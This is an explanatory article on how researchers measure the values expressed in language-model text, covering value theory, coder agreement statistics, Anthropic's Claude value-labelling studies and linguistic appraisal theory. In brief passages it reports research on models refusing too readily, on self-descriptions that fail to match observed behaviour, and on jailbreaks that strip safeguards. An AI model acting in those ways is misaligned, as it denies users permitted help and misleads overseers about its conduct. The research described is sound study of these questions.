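# Using linguistic theories of stance to measure the values expressed in language model text

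## Values, evaluations and agreement between coders

People ask large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, for advice, and that advice expresses values, such as ideas about what is fair, safe, honest or worth keeping. Researchers can study which values a model expresses by asking it survey questions or by labelling the values in the text it writes. Labelling is difficult because text can mention a value without expressing approval of it. Linguists have spent decades describing how wording shows approval and whose approval it is. Researchers can use two bodies of this work, appraisal theory and stance theory, to label values more carefully.

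Suppose a user who has inherited half of a family bakery asks an assistant whether to modernise it, and the assistant answers:

> Your father wants the bakery to stay as it is for the sake of tradition. Tradition is a poor reason to keep losing money. But the tradition of baking by hand is worth preserving, and I would build the new shop around it.

The answer mentions tradition three times. The first mention reports what the father values without taking a position, the second rejects tradition as a reason, and the third endorses a tradition in the assistant's own voice. A plain count of the word gives a score of three. Counting only endorsements gives one, and subtracting the rejection from the endorsement gives zero. Depending on the scoring method, the same forty-odd words can therefore make the model look strongly attached to tradition, mildly attached or neutral. Someone who simply counts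 the word unknowingly chooses the first interpretation.

### What a value is

Most of the definitions of values that researchers now apply to models come from psychology. Steinert (2023), in *Psychology and Value*, identifies the theories of Milton Rokeach and Shalom Schwartz as especially influential. In 1973, Rokeach defined a value as an enduring belief that one way of behaving (such as courage or politeness) or one end state of life (such as self-respect or pleasure) is preferable to its opposite. Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, describes values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives.

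Schwartz describes values as standards that people use to choose and judge actions, policies and one another. Values also apply across situations, so someone who values honesty applies it both when filing a tax return and when a friend asks for an opinion. A value is therefore a standard, such as honesty or tradition, for judging options as better or worse. A value expression is a passage of text that conveys a value, regardless of who holds it.

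Schwartz's theory distinguishes ten basic values, which he takes people in all cultures to recognise:

- **Self-direction:** independent thought and action
- **Stimulation:** excitement, novelty and challenge
- **Hedonism:** pleasure for oneself
- **Achievement:** personal success by the standards of one's society
- **Power:** status, and control over people and resources
- **Security:** safety and stability, for oneself and for society
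- **Conformity:** holding back from what would upset others or break social norms
- **Tradition:** respect for the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion
- **Benevolence:** the welfare of the people one is often in contact with
- **Universalism:** tolerance and protection for all people and for nature

Schwartz arranges the basic values in a circle. Neighbouring values share a motive, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict, as stimulation does with tradition. The borders between neighbours are partly a matter of convenience. Schwartz wrote in 1992 that his way of dividing the circle was arbitrary, and *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divided the same circle into 19 narrower values. Where the borders fall affects which label a coder chooses. Tradition and conformity both ask people to put the expectations of others before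 their own wishes, but Schwartz separates them by what a person defers to, which is customs and ideas for tradition and people such as parents or bosses for conformity. An heir might keep the family bakery unchanged to honour the old way of baking, which is tradition, or to avoid a quarrel with their father, which is conformity. A short answer may not reveal which motive is at work.

A value differs from a single evaluation, which is a verdict on one target (a person, thing or claim), such as "This loaf is excellent." (Psychologists call a lasting evaluation of this kind an attitude, a word that has another meaning in appraisal theory.) Evaluations often rest on values, but different values can lead to the same evaluation. More than 35,000 respondents to the European Social Survey of 2002–3 filled in a values scale and also said how far they agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free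 to live as they wish. Schwartz reports that people who gave more weight to tradition and conformity tended to agree less, while people who gave more weight to universalism (concern for everybody's welfare) or to hedonism (concern for one's own pleasure) tended to agree more. A coder who finds the same favourable evaluation in a model's answer therefore cannot tell from the evaluation alone which value it conveys.

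A preference is weaker still, since someone who picks rye over white bread need not think that rye is better by any standard. The anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn, whose definition the *Values* entry of the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society quotes, tied values to the desirable, meaning what people think they ought to want rather than just what they happen to want. People also give their values as reasons. When a model recommends one option over another, the recommendation shows a preference, but only the reason for it shows a value, and the text may state that reason, imply it or leave it out.

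### Asking a model and reading what it writes

The older method of measuring a model's values is to give it questionnaire items designed for people and average its ratings for each value. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the World Values Survey to send 150,000 queries to each of 106 models, and compared the results on Schwartz's ten values with those of about 95,000 human respondents. The models were close together, and most were further from their nearest country than any two countries were from each other. Questionnaires are attractive mainly because they allow comparisons like this. Every model and every person answers the same items, and the answers are numbers, so nobody has to interpret them.

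Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, ran World Values Survey items in three languages and compared the answers with those of people in five countries. The results changed significantly with whether the model answered immediately or reasoned first, and with whether it always produced the most probable next word or drew from several likely ones, so such survey scores are less reliable than they look.

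Questionnaire scores are also a doubtful guide to the values a model expresses in ordinary use. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, gave eight open models two versions of a questionnaire built on Schwartz's theory. They then computed how probable each model made 520 ready-made responses to real users' queries. The responses came from Value Portrait, an earlier dataset that links responses to values through the ratings of 681 people. A model's value rankings from the two questionnaires were similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.74, but their average correlation with the rankings from the response probabilities was only about 0.3. Among people, questionnaire scores did help to predict which responses a person would identify with, so the two instruments are at least partly related. Song and colleagues attribute part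 of the gap to the wording of the questionnaire items, which makes the value being tested easy to recognise. When they reworded the items to hide it, the models' answers became less consistent.

The other method is to label the values in the free text a model writes for its users. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) did this with conversations between Claude and its users. The method's appeal is that the evidence is the text people read. Song and colleagues deliberately avoided it because they judged that labels on open-ended answers contain enough errors to spoil the resulting profile. Their own response probabilities come from fixed answers, so they do not show what a model would have written unprompted. The risk of labelling errors is the reason to use linguistics for free text and not for questionnaires. A questionnaire item fixes the topic and the value at stake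 in advance, and researchers take the rating as the model's own. With free text, coders have to work out from the wording what the topic is, which value is at stake and whether the view expressed is the model's own.

### What a coder decides

A coder is a person or model that assigns labels to text. A language model in this role is called a model judge. To code a passage for values, the coder decides whether the wording is evaluative, what it is about, whose evaluation it is (its source), and which value it conveys. A careful coder might record the following for the bakery answer.

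| Wording | Evaluative? | Target | Source | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "for the sake of tradition" | yes | the bakery as it stands | the father | tradition |
| "a poor reason to go on losing money" | yes | tradition, as a reason | the assistant | tradition, which the assistant rejects; perhaps also a second value |
| "worth keeping" | yes | baking by hand | the assistant | tradition, which the assistant endorses |

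Endorsement here means that the writer commits to an evaluation in their own voice. Only the last row is an endorsement of tradition. The source column attributes the father's opinion to him, so that opinion doesn't count toward the assistant's score.

The middle row shows that naming the value can be hard even when the source is clear. Calling tradition a poor reason to lose money relies on some other standard, which isn't named in the answer. It might be security, since the business has to survive, or power, since Schwartz counts wealth under power. Two sensible coders could disagree about which it is, and a search for value words would miss it.

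### Reliability and validity

Readers of a study need to know how often its coders disagree. Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent coding gives the same labels. Validity is the degree to which a score measures what its makers say it measures. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, treat reliability as a precondition for showing validity, because if coders are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the scheme does not suit the data. Agreement alone does not establish validity, because coders can share a bias. For example, two coders who tick "tradition" wherever the word occurs will agree perfectly about the bakery answer, but both will wrongly attribute the father's opinion to the assistant.

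*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) shows that a questionnaire models answer about themselves can pass the usual checks of internal consistency and still fail to match what people see in their answers. Contreras wrote 300 items about habits typical of language models, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers, and put each item to 25 models 30 times. The answers fell into five traits, and Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency among items, was at least 0.93 for each. Then 151 people rated samples of the models' open answers for the same traits. On average, the self-descriptions correlated only 0.09 with these ratings. Noise in the human ratings does not explain the result, because correcting for it left the correlations near zero for every trait except verbosity. The traits are styles of behaviour rather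 than values, and estimates from 25 models are rough.

Contreras also had three language models rate the answers. For responsiveness, a trait close to general helpfulness, the self-descriptions correlated 0.53 with the model judges' ratings and only 0.18 with the human ratings. Contreras regards this as suggestive because it rests on a single test that barely reached significance. If the result replicates, good agreement between two models' labels in a study could come partly from habits the models share.

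### Correcting agreement for chance

The simplest figure for reliability is raw agreement, the share of items to which two coders give the same label. It flatters coders whenever one label is much commoner than the other, because they will then often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

Aₒ is the observed agreement and Aₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is the agreement the coders reached beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have reached beyond chance. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

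Suppose two coders read 100 answers and mark whether each one endorses tradition.

| | B: endorses | B: does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: endorses** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **A: does not** | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 5 + 85 = 90 of the 100 answers, so Aₒ is 0.90. Each coder says "endorses" 10 times in 100. If they assigned labels at random at those rates, both would say "endorses" with probability 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01 and both would say "does not" with probability 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44.

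The table shows why kappa is so much lower than raw agreement. At least one coder saw an endorsement in 15 answers, but both saw it in only 5 of those. Raw agreement is still 0.90 because it also counts the 85 easy negatives. If the labels had been evenly spread, with 45 joint endorsements, 45 joint negatives and the same 10 disagreements, raw agreement would have been the same, but kappa would have been 0.80.

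Artstein and Poesio discuss this effect as the prevalence problem. When most items fall into one category, a high kappa is very hard to reach. This strictness seems right for measuring values, at least where endorsements are rare, because the rare label is the one being studied, although it can be seen as unfair to careful coders.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It estimates chance disagreement from the pooled labels of all coders, so it works with any number of coders and with missing labels, as *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021) explains. Researchers can also weight disagreements differently, so that confusing tradition with conformity can count for less than confusing tradition with stimulation. With equal weights, alpha is about 0.45 for the 100 answers above. Social scientists commonly ask for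 at least 0.80 and draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.67 and 0.80.

### Appraisal theory and stance theory

A low figure shows that coders disagree but not which of their four decisions went wrong, and linguistic theories can help identify it. Linguists in Sydney developed appraisal theory in the 1990s, in the tradition of Michael Halliday, who studied grammar as a set of choices for making meaning. J. R. Martin and P. R. R. White gave the theory its standard form in *The Language of Evaluation* (2005), which divides evaluation in English into attitude (the feeling or assessment itself), engagement (how a writer adopts a position or keeps a distance from it) and graduation (how strongly the writer puts it). Stance theory is a looser group of approaches. Douglas Biber and Edward Finegan studied the words and constructions speakers use to mark their feelings and judgements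 about what they are saying. In 2007 John Du Bois described stance as a triangle: in taking a position on an object, a speaker also takes up a position relative to other people. The term's uses have since multiplied, and in *Enhancing user stance detection on social media using language models*, Bhattacharya, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted 28 distinct uses of "stance" in 19 studies. For coding, stance is the position a writer takes towards an object or claim, and thereby towards other people. Bhattacharya and colleagues add that a stance is generally public, whereas an attitude in the psychologist's sense is private. A coder can therefore record the stance in a model's answer without deciding whether the model holds any view of its own.

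## What one large study counted as an expressed value

*Values in the Wild*, a study of Claude's conversations with its users, is the main worked example of labelling values in free text, and later studies have reused its prompts and its list of values. Huang and colleagues, who work at Claude's developer Anthropic, defined a value as any "normative consideration", meaning a consideration about what is good or what someone ought to do, that seems to shape a model's answer to a subjective question. They judged this influence from the responses alone and made no claim about the model's inner workings. Their definition covers more than evaluations, because a consideration can shape a response that contains no evaluation.

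### From 700,000 conversations to 3,307 values

The team started with a random sample of 700,000 Claude.ai conversations from one week in February 2025, 91% of which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, then rated how much subjective judgement the task in each conversation required, on a four-level scale. The lowest level includes requests such as the chemical formula for photosynthesis, and the highest includes questions such as whether to leave a city tech job for a rural homestead. The team kept the top two levels, which left 308,210 conversations, or 44% of the sample.

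The filter removed factual conversations but kept technical work. Designing a database or planning a trip to Italy counts as subjective because the best answer depends on the user's circumstances. The percentages below for how often Claude expressed a given value, such as helpfulness, are shares of the conversations that remained. The technical work among them helps explain why labels such as "technical excellence" rank so high.

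Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each remaining conversation and listed the values it found, in one to four words each. It chose its own words instead of using a fixed list such as Schwartz's ten. In separate passes, it also listed the user's values and classified Claude's reaction to them, from strong support to strong resistance. For privacy, no person read the conversations, and the team discarded labels that appeared in only one or a few of them.

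This produced 3,307 different labels for Claude's values and 2,483 for users' values. Many of Claude's labels overlap. For example, "technical excellence", "technical competence" and "technical precision" are separate entries. Claude's side of a conversation received four labels on average, and only 1.4% of conversations received none. The team then grouped Claude's labels into increasingly broad clusters, ending with five. Practical values, such as efficiency, made up 31.4% of all occurrences, and epistemic values, which concern knowledge and reasoning, made up 22.2%.

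### Three prompts with different exclusions

The model listed values using three prompts. The main prompt covered Claude's values, another covered the user's, and a third, written for a side analysis, covered the values Claude states outright.

| | Claude's values (main prompt) | User's values | Claude's stated values |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What counts** | values Claude expresses or demonstrates, including through its choices and framing | values the user states directly | values Claude states directly |
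| **Help or facts on a topic that involves values** | no exclusion | asking for them does not count without a value judgement | giving them does not count without a value judgement |
| **Text that someone else wrote** | no exclusion | does not count if the user only shares it for editing or review | does not count if Claude only edits or transforms it |
| **Text written to order** | no exclusion | no rule | does not count if it is only as value-laden as the request requires |
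| **Ordinary politeness and professionalism** | no exclusion | no rule | do not count unless Claude gives them special emphasis |

Most of these exclusions are distinctions of stance. A user doesn't adopt a sermon's values by pasting it in for proofreading, and an assistant doesn't endorse a religion's prohibitions by explaining them. The rule on text written to order concerns voice, or whom a passage speaks for, a subject on which linguists and sociologists have theories. Huang and colleagues wrote the exclusions without such a theory, as practical instructions for a model. The prompts therefore don't define expressing a value, and they have no rule for a user who quotes someone else within their own message. The rule on text written to order is also hard to apply, because the coder has to imagine the least value-laden text that would have satisfied the request.

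The main prompt has none of these exclusions. Its first instruction is to look for places where Claude endorses the user's values and helps the user achieve them, which treats endorsing and helping as one thing. Suppose the father from the bakery example asks an assistant to polish a shop sign that his own father wrote: "Baked by hand since 1962. Some things should never change." A coder following the prompt for users' values would leave tradition off the father's list because he did not write the sign, but a coder following the main prompt could put it on the assistant's list, even though the assistant only tidied the wording. The prompts differ because of privacy, not because of a view about language. The researchers were deliberately cautious about attributing values to people, and less so about attributing them to Claude.

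A capable model may draw the missing distinctions anyway. Huang and colleagues ran their prompts on a public conversation in which a user asked an assistant to prove that currency trading is forbidden in Islam. The assistant reported that some scholars object to it as speculation and others permit it under conditions, and declined to take a side. The main prompt produced "epistemic humility", "religious respect", "neutrality" and "deference to expertise". None of these is a value the assistant merely reported, such as the scholars' insistence on certainty in transactions. But one example can't show how consistently the model does this across 308,210 conversations.

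### Stated and demonstrated values

The results depend heavily on the prompt. These are the shares of conversations in which the main prompt and the stated-values prompt detected each of eight of Claude's most common values.

| Value | Expressed or demonstrated | Stated |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 23.4% | 2.5% |
| Professionalism | 22.9% | 0.9% |
| Transparency | 17.4% | 3.7% |
| Clarity | 16.6% | 3.1% |
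| Thoroughness | 14.3% | 4.0% |
| Efficiency | 6.6% | 1.0% |
| Authenticity | 6.0% | 2.4% |
| Accuracy | 5.3% | 1.8% |

Helpfulness drops from first place to fifth, behind thoroughness, transparency, clarity and intellectual honesty. Professionalism drops from second place to the same level as harm prevention and empathy. The two columns describe the same conversations, so a ranking of Claude's values depends heavily on the rule for counting them.

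The stated-values prompt changes several things at once, so the gap doesn't measure how much text voices values that Claude does not endorse. The prompt excludes values that Claude only demonstrates, text written to order, and the polite and professional behaviour that people expect of any assistant. The figure for professionalism was therefore bound to fall, whatever Claude wrote. To measure the effect of each exclusion, researchers would have to add them to the main prompt one at a time, and Huang and colleagues report no such comparison. A low stated figure also doesn't mean that Claude gives helpfulness little weight, since an assistant can be helpful without saying so.

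In another of the study's published examples, a user asked an assistant to shorten the titles of some products, including an artificial cake, for a shopping website, and the assistant did so. The main prompt returned "helpfulness", "efficiency", "clarity" and "practical competence", while the stated-values prompt returned nothing. The assistant had written a greeting and two product titles, and had expressed no evaluation of its own. "Clarity" describes a quality of the titles that the user had asked for, and the prompt for users' values also returned "clarity" and "efficiency".

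Several of the most common labels in the study are of this kind. An answer can be clear or thorough without judging anything for its clarity or thoroughness. The main prompt lists such labels together with those that rest on an evaluation in the text, such as "the tradition of baking by hand is worth preserving". Appraisal theory can help a coder separate the two kinds, but it describes evaluative wording, so it is little help in deciding whether an answer is thorough.

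The study also found that Claude states values more often when it disagrees with the user. At least one stated value appeared in 91.4% of conversations with strong resistance, 59.2% of those with strong support, and 36.9% of those in which the user expressed no values. Huang and colleagues suggest that resistance forces the model to spell out its principles and may reveal its core priorities. That is plausible, but the study's definitions also contribute to the difference. "Strong resistance" includes conversations in which Claude actively promotes opposing values, which will often involve stating them. Supportive conversations probably contain more text that Claude wrote for the user, much of which the stated-values prompt excludes.

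### What the reviewers checked

Six reviewers checked the extraction on 80 conversations. Privacy rules prevented them from seeing the main sample, so they used conversations that users had submitted as feedback, which may not be typical. Huang and colleagues asked them to think of the values they would have listed themselves, then judge whether the model's list covered those values and whether the model inferred too much or too little in its written reasoning. The model's output matched the reviewers' judgement in 98.8% of cases for Claude's values (with a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points), 93.8% for users' values and 90.0% for the type of response. If each conversation received one verdict, 98.8% means that the output passed for 79 of the 80 conversations.

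The researchers did not test whether reviewers agreed with each other, and they list this as a limitation. This matters because approving a proposed label is an easier test than choosing one independently. For the bakery answer, one model might propose "tradition" and "financial prudence", and another might propose "craftsmanship" and "family heritage". A reasonable reviewer could approve either list. If two people wrote their own lists, they might produce exactly these two, which would reveal their disagreement. Seeing a label first also draws a reviewer's attention to the text that supports it. Asking reviewers to think of their own labels beforehand reduces this effect, but the study does not compare those labels.

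The stated-values prompt also scored 98.8%, so reviewers were equally satisfied with two methods that put helpfulness at 23.4% and 2.5%. Their approval is evidence that each set of labels fits its instructions, but it can't show which instructions better capture the values Claude expresses.

Other value studies show that support for a label can differ greatly from independent agreement. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), at least one of two annotators chose the same label as the models for 95.0% of texts, but the two annotators chose the same label as each other for only 62.4%. For *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026), which follows Huang and colleagues' extraction method, two researchers reviewed 800 proposed values, accepted 92% of them and agreed closely on which to accept (κ = 0.833). Even with this agreement, they might not have named the same values unprompted. For *What Do People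 Actually Want From AI?* (2026), a second annotator worked without the model's labels, which is a stricter check.

An approval test is harder to pass when annotators also see wrong answers. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) reused the main prompt with a smaller model from Mistral to sort training data by value. They then showed annotators 100 responses for each of 15 values. Each response came with the value the model had extracted and three distractors, and annotators could choose all of them, some or none. On average, at least one of three annotators chose the extracted value for about 77% of responses. The figure was 99% for violence and 38% for empathy. In 46% of the examples, there was no value that all three annotators chose.

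The weaker extraction model may explain part of the drop from 98.8%, so comparing the two percentages does not isolate the effect of the different tests. Arora and colleagues say the figure for empathy is low because it is a "default" value, which annotators expect from every assistant and so fail to mark. Huang and colleagues' reviewers had similar trouble distinguishing ordinary helpfulness from support that went further. If people apply different thresholds for default values, the most common labels in the study could be among the least reliable.

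### Prayers and marketing copy

The reviewers also had trouble with text that users request, such as whether "religious devotion" should count as one of Claude's values when a user asks for a prayer and Claude writes one. Huang and colleagues note that devotion guides the content of the prayer, which satisfies their definition, but they doubt that this means Claude holds the value. They add that Claude's willingness to write the prayer implies some acceptance, since Claude refuses requests it strongly disagrees with.

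That inference is fairly weak, because willingness to write a text shows at most that Claude does not strongly object to it. An assistant may write a Catholic prayer, a Hindu prayer and a speech for an atheist society in one afternoon, and we can conclude that it tolerates all three outlooks but not which one it favours. The researchers distinguish between accommodating a request and endorsing a viewpoint, but they don't build that distinction into the main count.

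The researchers found the line harder to draw for real-world material such as marketing copy than for short stories. The error also affected the labels for Claude's reactions. When a user asked for persuasive text, such as a social media post, the model often classified Claude as strongly supporting the user's values, because the task was to express those values as compellingly as possible. The study's figure for strong support, 28.2% of conversations, is therefore probably too high, though the researchers do not estimate by how much.

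Comparisons between models have the same weakness. Claude 3 Opus showed strong support in 43.8% of its conversations and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 27.8%. Users mostly used Opus for writing, and its two most common types of task were academic papers and fiction. When Huang and colleagues compared only creative writing, Opus still showed strong support more often, at 58.7% against 40.2% for their main sample. The mix of tasks therefore does not explain the whole difference. The labels do not show whether Opus endorses its users' values more readily or just writes what they request with more conviction.

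The researchers kept the definition broad because they wanted to capture the priorities that operate in everyday use, many of which are never stated. For example, an assistant that presents several sides of a dispute demonstrates fairness even if it never mentions fairness. They drew on the economist Paul Samuelson's idea of revealed preference, which holds that choices show what someone prefers. They also kept ordinary helpfulness and professionalism because these make up a large part of what Claude expresses.

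This is a good defence if the study is meant to measure which values reach people through Claude's text. Customers who read the bakery's sign encounter an appeal to tradition, whoever ordered it. The defence is weaker if the study is meant to measure what Claude itself favours, which matters when the researchers use the results to judge whether training has worked. In its summary of the study, Anthropic concedes that deciding what counts as expressing a value is "inherently fuzzy", and attributes rare labels such as "dominance" and "amorality" mainly to jailbreaks, in which users trick the model into dropping its safeguards. Jailbreaks probably do explain many of these labels, but a villain's speech in an ordinary story could be given the same ones.

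### Later versions of the method

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* replaced the open-ended labels with a fixed list. The researchers merged the 3,307 labels by hand into 339 and had Claude mark each one as present or absent in 309,815 new conversations across three models and 20 languages. A fixed list makes independent coding easier to compare, because two coders can no longer differ merely by choosing different words for the same value. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, the labels came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models studied.

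The follow-up also adjusted for each conversation's task, topic and user-expressed values, which partly corrects for text that users requested. If prayers are usually labelled "religious devotion", a model no longer looks devout just because its users ask for many prayers. But the adjustment works on averages and does not identify whose voice a passage is in. If one model writes more fervent prayers than another, that can still be measured as a difference in values.

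*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) instead narrows what counts as an expressed value. It reuses the original list of values for debates in which models decide who is at fault, but counts only the values a model uses to determine fault. It leaves out those the model invokes when replying to the other models, so that courtesy towards them is not counted as a moral principle.

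Researchers can also label a value's presence separately from the text's stance towards it. The bakery answer rejects tradition as a reason for losing money, but labelling tradition only as "present" doesn't record that rejection. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) first records whether a value occurs, then scores the text's stance towards it as −1, 0 or +1.

*VAL-Bench* (2025), a test of whether models express consistent values, does not always separate acknowledging a value from supporting it. Under one of its prompts, stating that something exists does not count as valuing it. Under another, the coder looks for values that a response "acknowledges" or demonstrates, and counts an affirmation in any part of the text as support. An answer that acknowledges the father's attachment to tradition and then overrules it could therefore count as supporting tradition.

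## Recognising evaluative wording

Coders have to find the evaluative wording in an answer before they can decide whether the answer supports tradition or merely acknowledges it. Evaluative wording presents something as good or bad, or conveys a feeling about it. Appraisal theory describes such wording in its attitude system. In their chapter *Attitude*, Martin and White (2005) divide this system into three regions that correspond roughly to emotion, ethics and aesthetics. They put emotion at the centre because people can express it almost from birth.

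### Affect, judgement and appreciation

Affect is the expression of feelings, as in "I'm uneasy about the loan." Judgement is the assessment of people's character and conduct, as in "Your sister was generous." Appreciation is the assessment of things, such as texts, performances and events, as in "The lease is inconsistent." Each category has subtypes, each with a positive and a negative side.

| Category | Subtype | Concerns | Positive | Negative |
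|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Affect** | happiness | mood, liking | cheerful | sad |
| | security | feeling safe | confident | anxious |
| | satisfaction | feelings about one's goals | pleased | bored |
| | inclination | desire or fear | longing | wary |
| **Judgement: social esteem** | normality | how usual someone is | fashionable | odd |
| | capacity | how able someone is | successful | unsuccessful |
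| | tenacity | how dependable someone is | reliable | unreliable |
| **Judgement: social sanction** | veracity | how truthful someone is | frank | dishonest |
| | propriety | how ethical someone is | fair | unfair |
| **Appreciation** | reaction | how a thing strikes people | exciting | tedious |
| | composition | how well a thing is put together | consistent | flawed |
| | valuation | what a thing is worth | profound | shallow |

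Some of the subtypes sound like values, as veracity resembles honesty, but they only classify the assessment.

A word alone does not always show whether an evaluation is positive or negative. The original system lists surprise under insecurity, a negative feeling. Ngo and Unsworth (2015), in *Reworking the appraisal framework in ESL research*, found that this did not fit the English conversations of Vietnamese students, one of whom was "very surprised" by high marks and clearly happy about them. They suggest treating surprise as a sign of some other feeling, which the coder identifies from the surrounding text. Martin and White offered their categories as "hypotheses", so such revisions are consistent with the theory.

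Graduation, the system for strength, consists of force and focus. Force scales a quality or an amount. A loan can be "slightly risky" or "extremely risky", and a plan can have "a few problems" or "many problems". Writers can also express force through their choice of word, such as "terrified" instead of "worried". Focus adjusts how well something fits a category that has no natural scale, so "a real bakery" sharpens the category and "a bakery, sort of" softens it. "Real" can hint at approval and "sort of" at the lack of it, though neither names a good or bad quality. A coder who records only that an evaluation is present will treat "slightly risky" and "extremely risky" as the same.

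### Testing a phrase with sentence frames

Martin and White suggest typical sentence frames for the three categories. Su and Hunston (2019), in *Language patterns and ATTITUDE revisited*, list them, and in slightly simplified form they are:

- **Affect:** a person feels *affect* about something
- **Judgement:** it was *judgement* of a person to do that
- **Appreciation:** a person considers something *appreciation*

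A coder tests a sentence by rewriting it to fit each frame and checking which version keeps the meaning. Here are four sentences an assistant might write to the heir of the family bakery.

| Sentence | Rewritten to fit a frame | Category |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm uneasy about the loan." | I feel uneasy about the loan. | affect |
| "Your sister was generous to run the shop unpaid." | It was generous of your sister to run the shop unpaid. | judgement |
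| "The lease is inconsistent." | I consider the lease inconsistent. | appreciation |
| "Your business plan is honest about the risks." | It was honest of you to set out the risks. *Or:* I consider the plan honest. | judgement or appreciation |

The sentence about the business plan fits two frames because "honest" usually describes people, but here it describes a document.

Su and Hunston point out two weaknesses in tests of this kind. Writers seldom use the frames themselves, so the coder has to paraphrase, and a paraphrase changes the meaning. Rewriting the sentence about the plan as "It was honest of you" moves the praise from the plan to the person who wrote it. Frames also add their own meaning to the words in them. For example, being "guilty of" something expresses judgement, while feeling "guilty about" it expresses affect.

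Su and Hunston review earlier research, which found that the frames only partly work and that the affect frame is the most promising. They looked for better tests among 51 grammatical patterns in which English adjectives occur, such as an adjective followed by "about" or "that". Only nine patterns occurred with a single category of attitude, and some of these are very rare. One appeared only four times in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts.

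In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) consider the frames inadequate for precise coding by people or software. The frames can still help a coder who is unsure how to classify an evaluative word. They are less useful for finding such words, because neutral words fit them too. For example, "I consider the lease long" fits the frame for appreciation, but "long" may only describe the lease's length.

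Often only the context shows whether a word is evaluative. Fuoli (2018), in *A stepwise method for annotating APPRAISAL*, gives the example of an advertisement that calls a music player "thin and light". Elsewhere these words might only describe the device, but in an advertisement they praise it. "Good" and "great" are plainly evaluative, but Fuoli notes that they are hard to classify because their meaning is so general.

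### Recording the wording and the target separately

Imamovic and colleagues had linguistics students classify sentences from TED talks. One student labelled "I think it's been a weird 100 years" as judgement, and another labelled it as appreciation. "Weird" is usually used to judge people, which may explain the first label. The researchers prefer appreciation because the target here is a period of time, but they add that the speaker could also be implicitly judging whoever made the century weird.

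Fuoli discusses a similar case, in which a reviewer calls a film a "deeply intelligent picture". "Intelligent" describes the film but also praises the director's mind. Coders can classify it as judgement, based on the word, or as appreciation, based on the target. Fuoli advises them to choose one rule, state it and apply it throughout, which many studies based on appraisal theory do not do.

Su and Hunston propose recording two choices instead of one: whether the target is a person or a thing, and whether the wording expresses a feeling or states an opinion. The combination determines the category.

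| | The wording expresses a feeling | The wording states an opinion |
|---|---|---|
| **The target is a person** | affect: "I'm angry with the landlord" | judgement: "The landlord is dishonest" |
| **The target is a thing** | appreciation: "a worrying lease" | appreciation: "an inconsistent lease" |

On this scheme, even "I'm uneasy about the loan" is closer to appreciation, because it uses a feeling to evaluate the loan. The category therefore depends on which version of the theory a study follows, but under any version coders can agree that the wording expresses unease and that its target is the loan.

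An evaluation's target and its wording provide different information. In "Your business plan is honest about the risks", the target, the business plan, is what the assistant approves of, and the word "honest" points to the standard behind the approval. A coder who records only "appreciation, positive" loses the reference to honesty, which a value study needs.

Recording both does not settle every case. Zeng, Dong and Fang (2024), in *Annotating Evaluative Language*, coded 120 newspaper editorials about the war in Ukraine. One editorial said that Putin's position was "at risk", which could express insecurity (affect) or assess a situation (appreciation). An assistant's warning that "Your savings are at risk" is ambiguous in the same way. Zeng and colleagues gave each phrase a single label, based on its most prominent aspect. This rule is simple to apply, but coders may disagree about which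 aspect is most prominent.

Coders also have to decide how much text to mark. Zeng and colleagues mark the shortest stretch that conveys the whole evaluation. In a sentence saying that Beijing is "best placed" to help negotiate peace, "best" alone seems to comment on something's worth, while "is best placed" assesses Beijing's ability. The choice affects how many evaluations coders count as well as how they categorise them. Fuoli quotes a company that claims a steadfast commitment to the highest standards of ethics, safety and corporate citizenship, and shows that coders could reasonably count from one to five evaluations in the sentence. If a value score counts evaluations, assistants that write in long lists will score higher under some marking rules than under others.

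### Inscribed and invoked attitude

Some evaluations contain no evaluative word. In appraisal theory, an attitude is inscribed when a word carries it, and invoked when facts or framing invite the reader to supply it. An assistant could advise against a loan in either way:

> The loan is reckless.

> The repayments would take 60% of what the bakery earns in a normal month.

"Reckless" inscribes a negative attitude. The sentence about repayments makes a checkable claim and leaves the reader to conclude that the loan is a bad idea.

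Writers can also push the reader towards a conclusion without an openly positive or negative word. In "The repayments would take fully 60% of the bakery's earnings, even in December", "fully" signals that the amount is high, and "even in December" signals that the reader might have expected better. A metaphor such as "The loan would be a millstone" is more forceful. Appraisal theory generally treats figurative language as invoking an attitude, although a metaphor this direct comes close to inscribing one.

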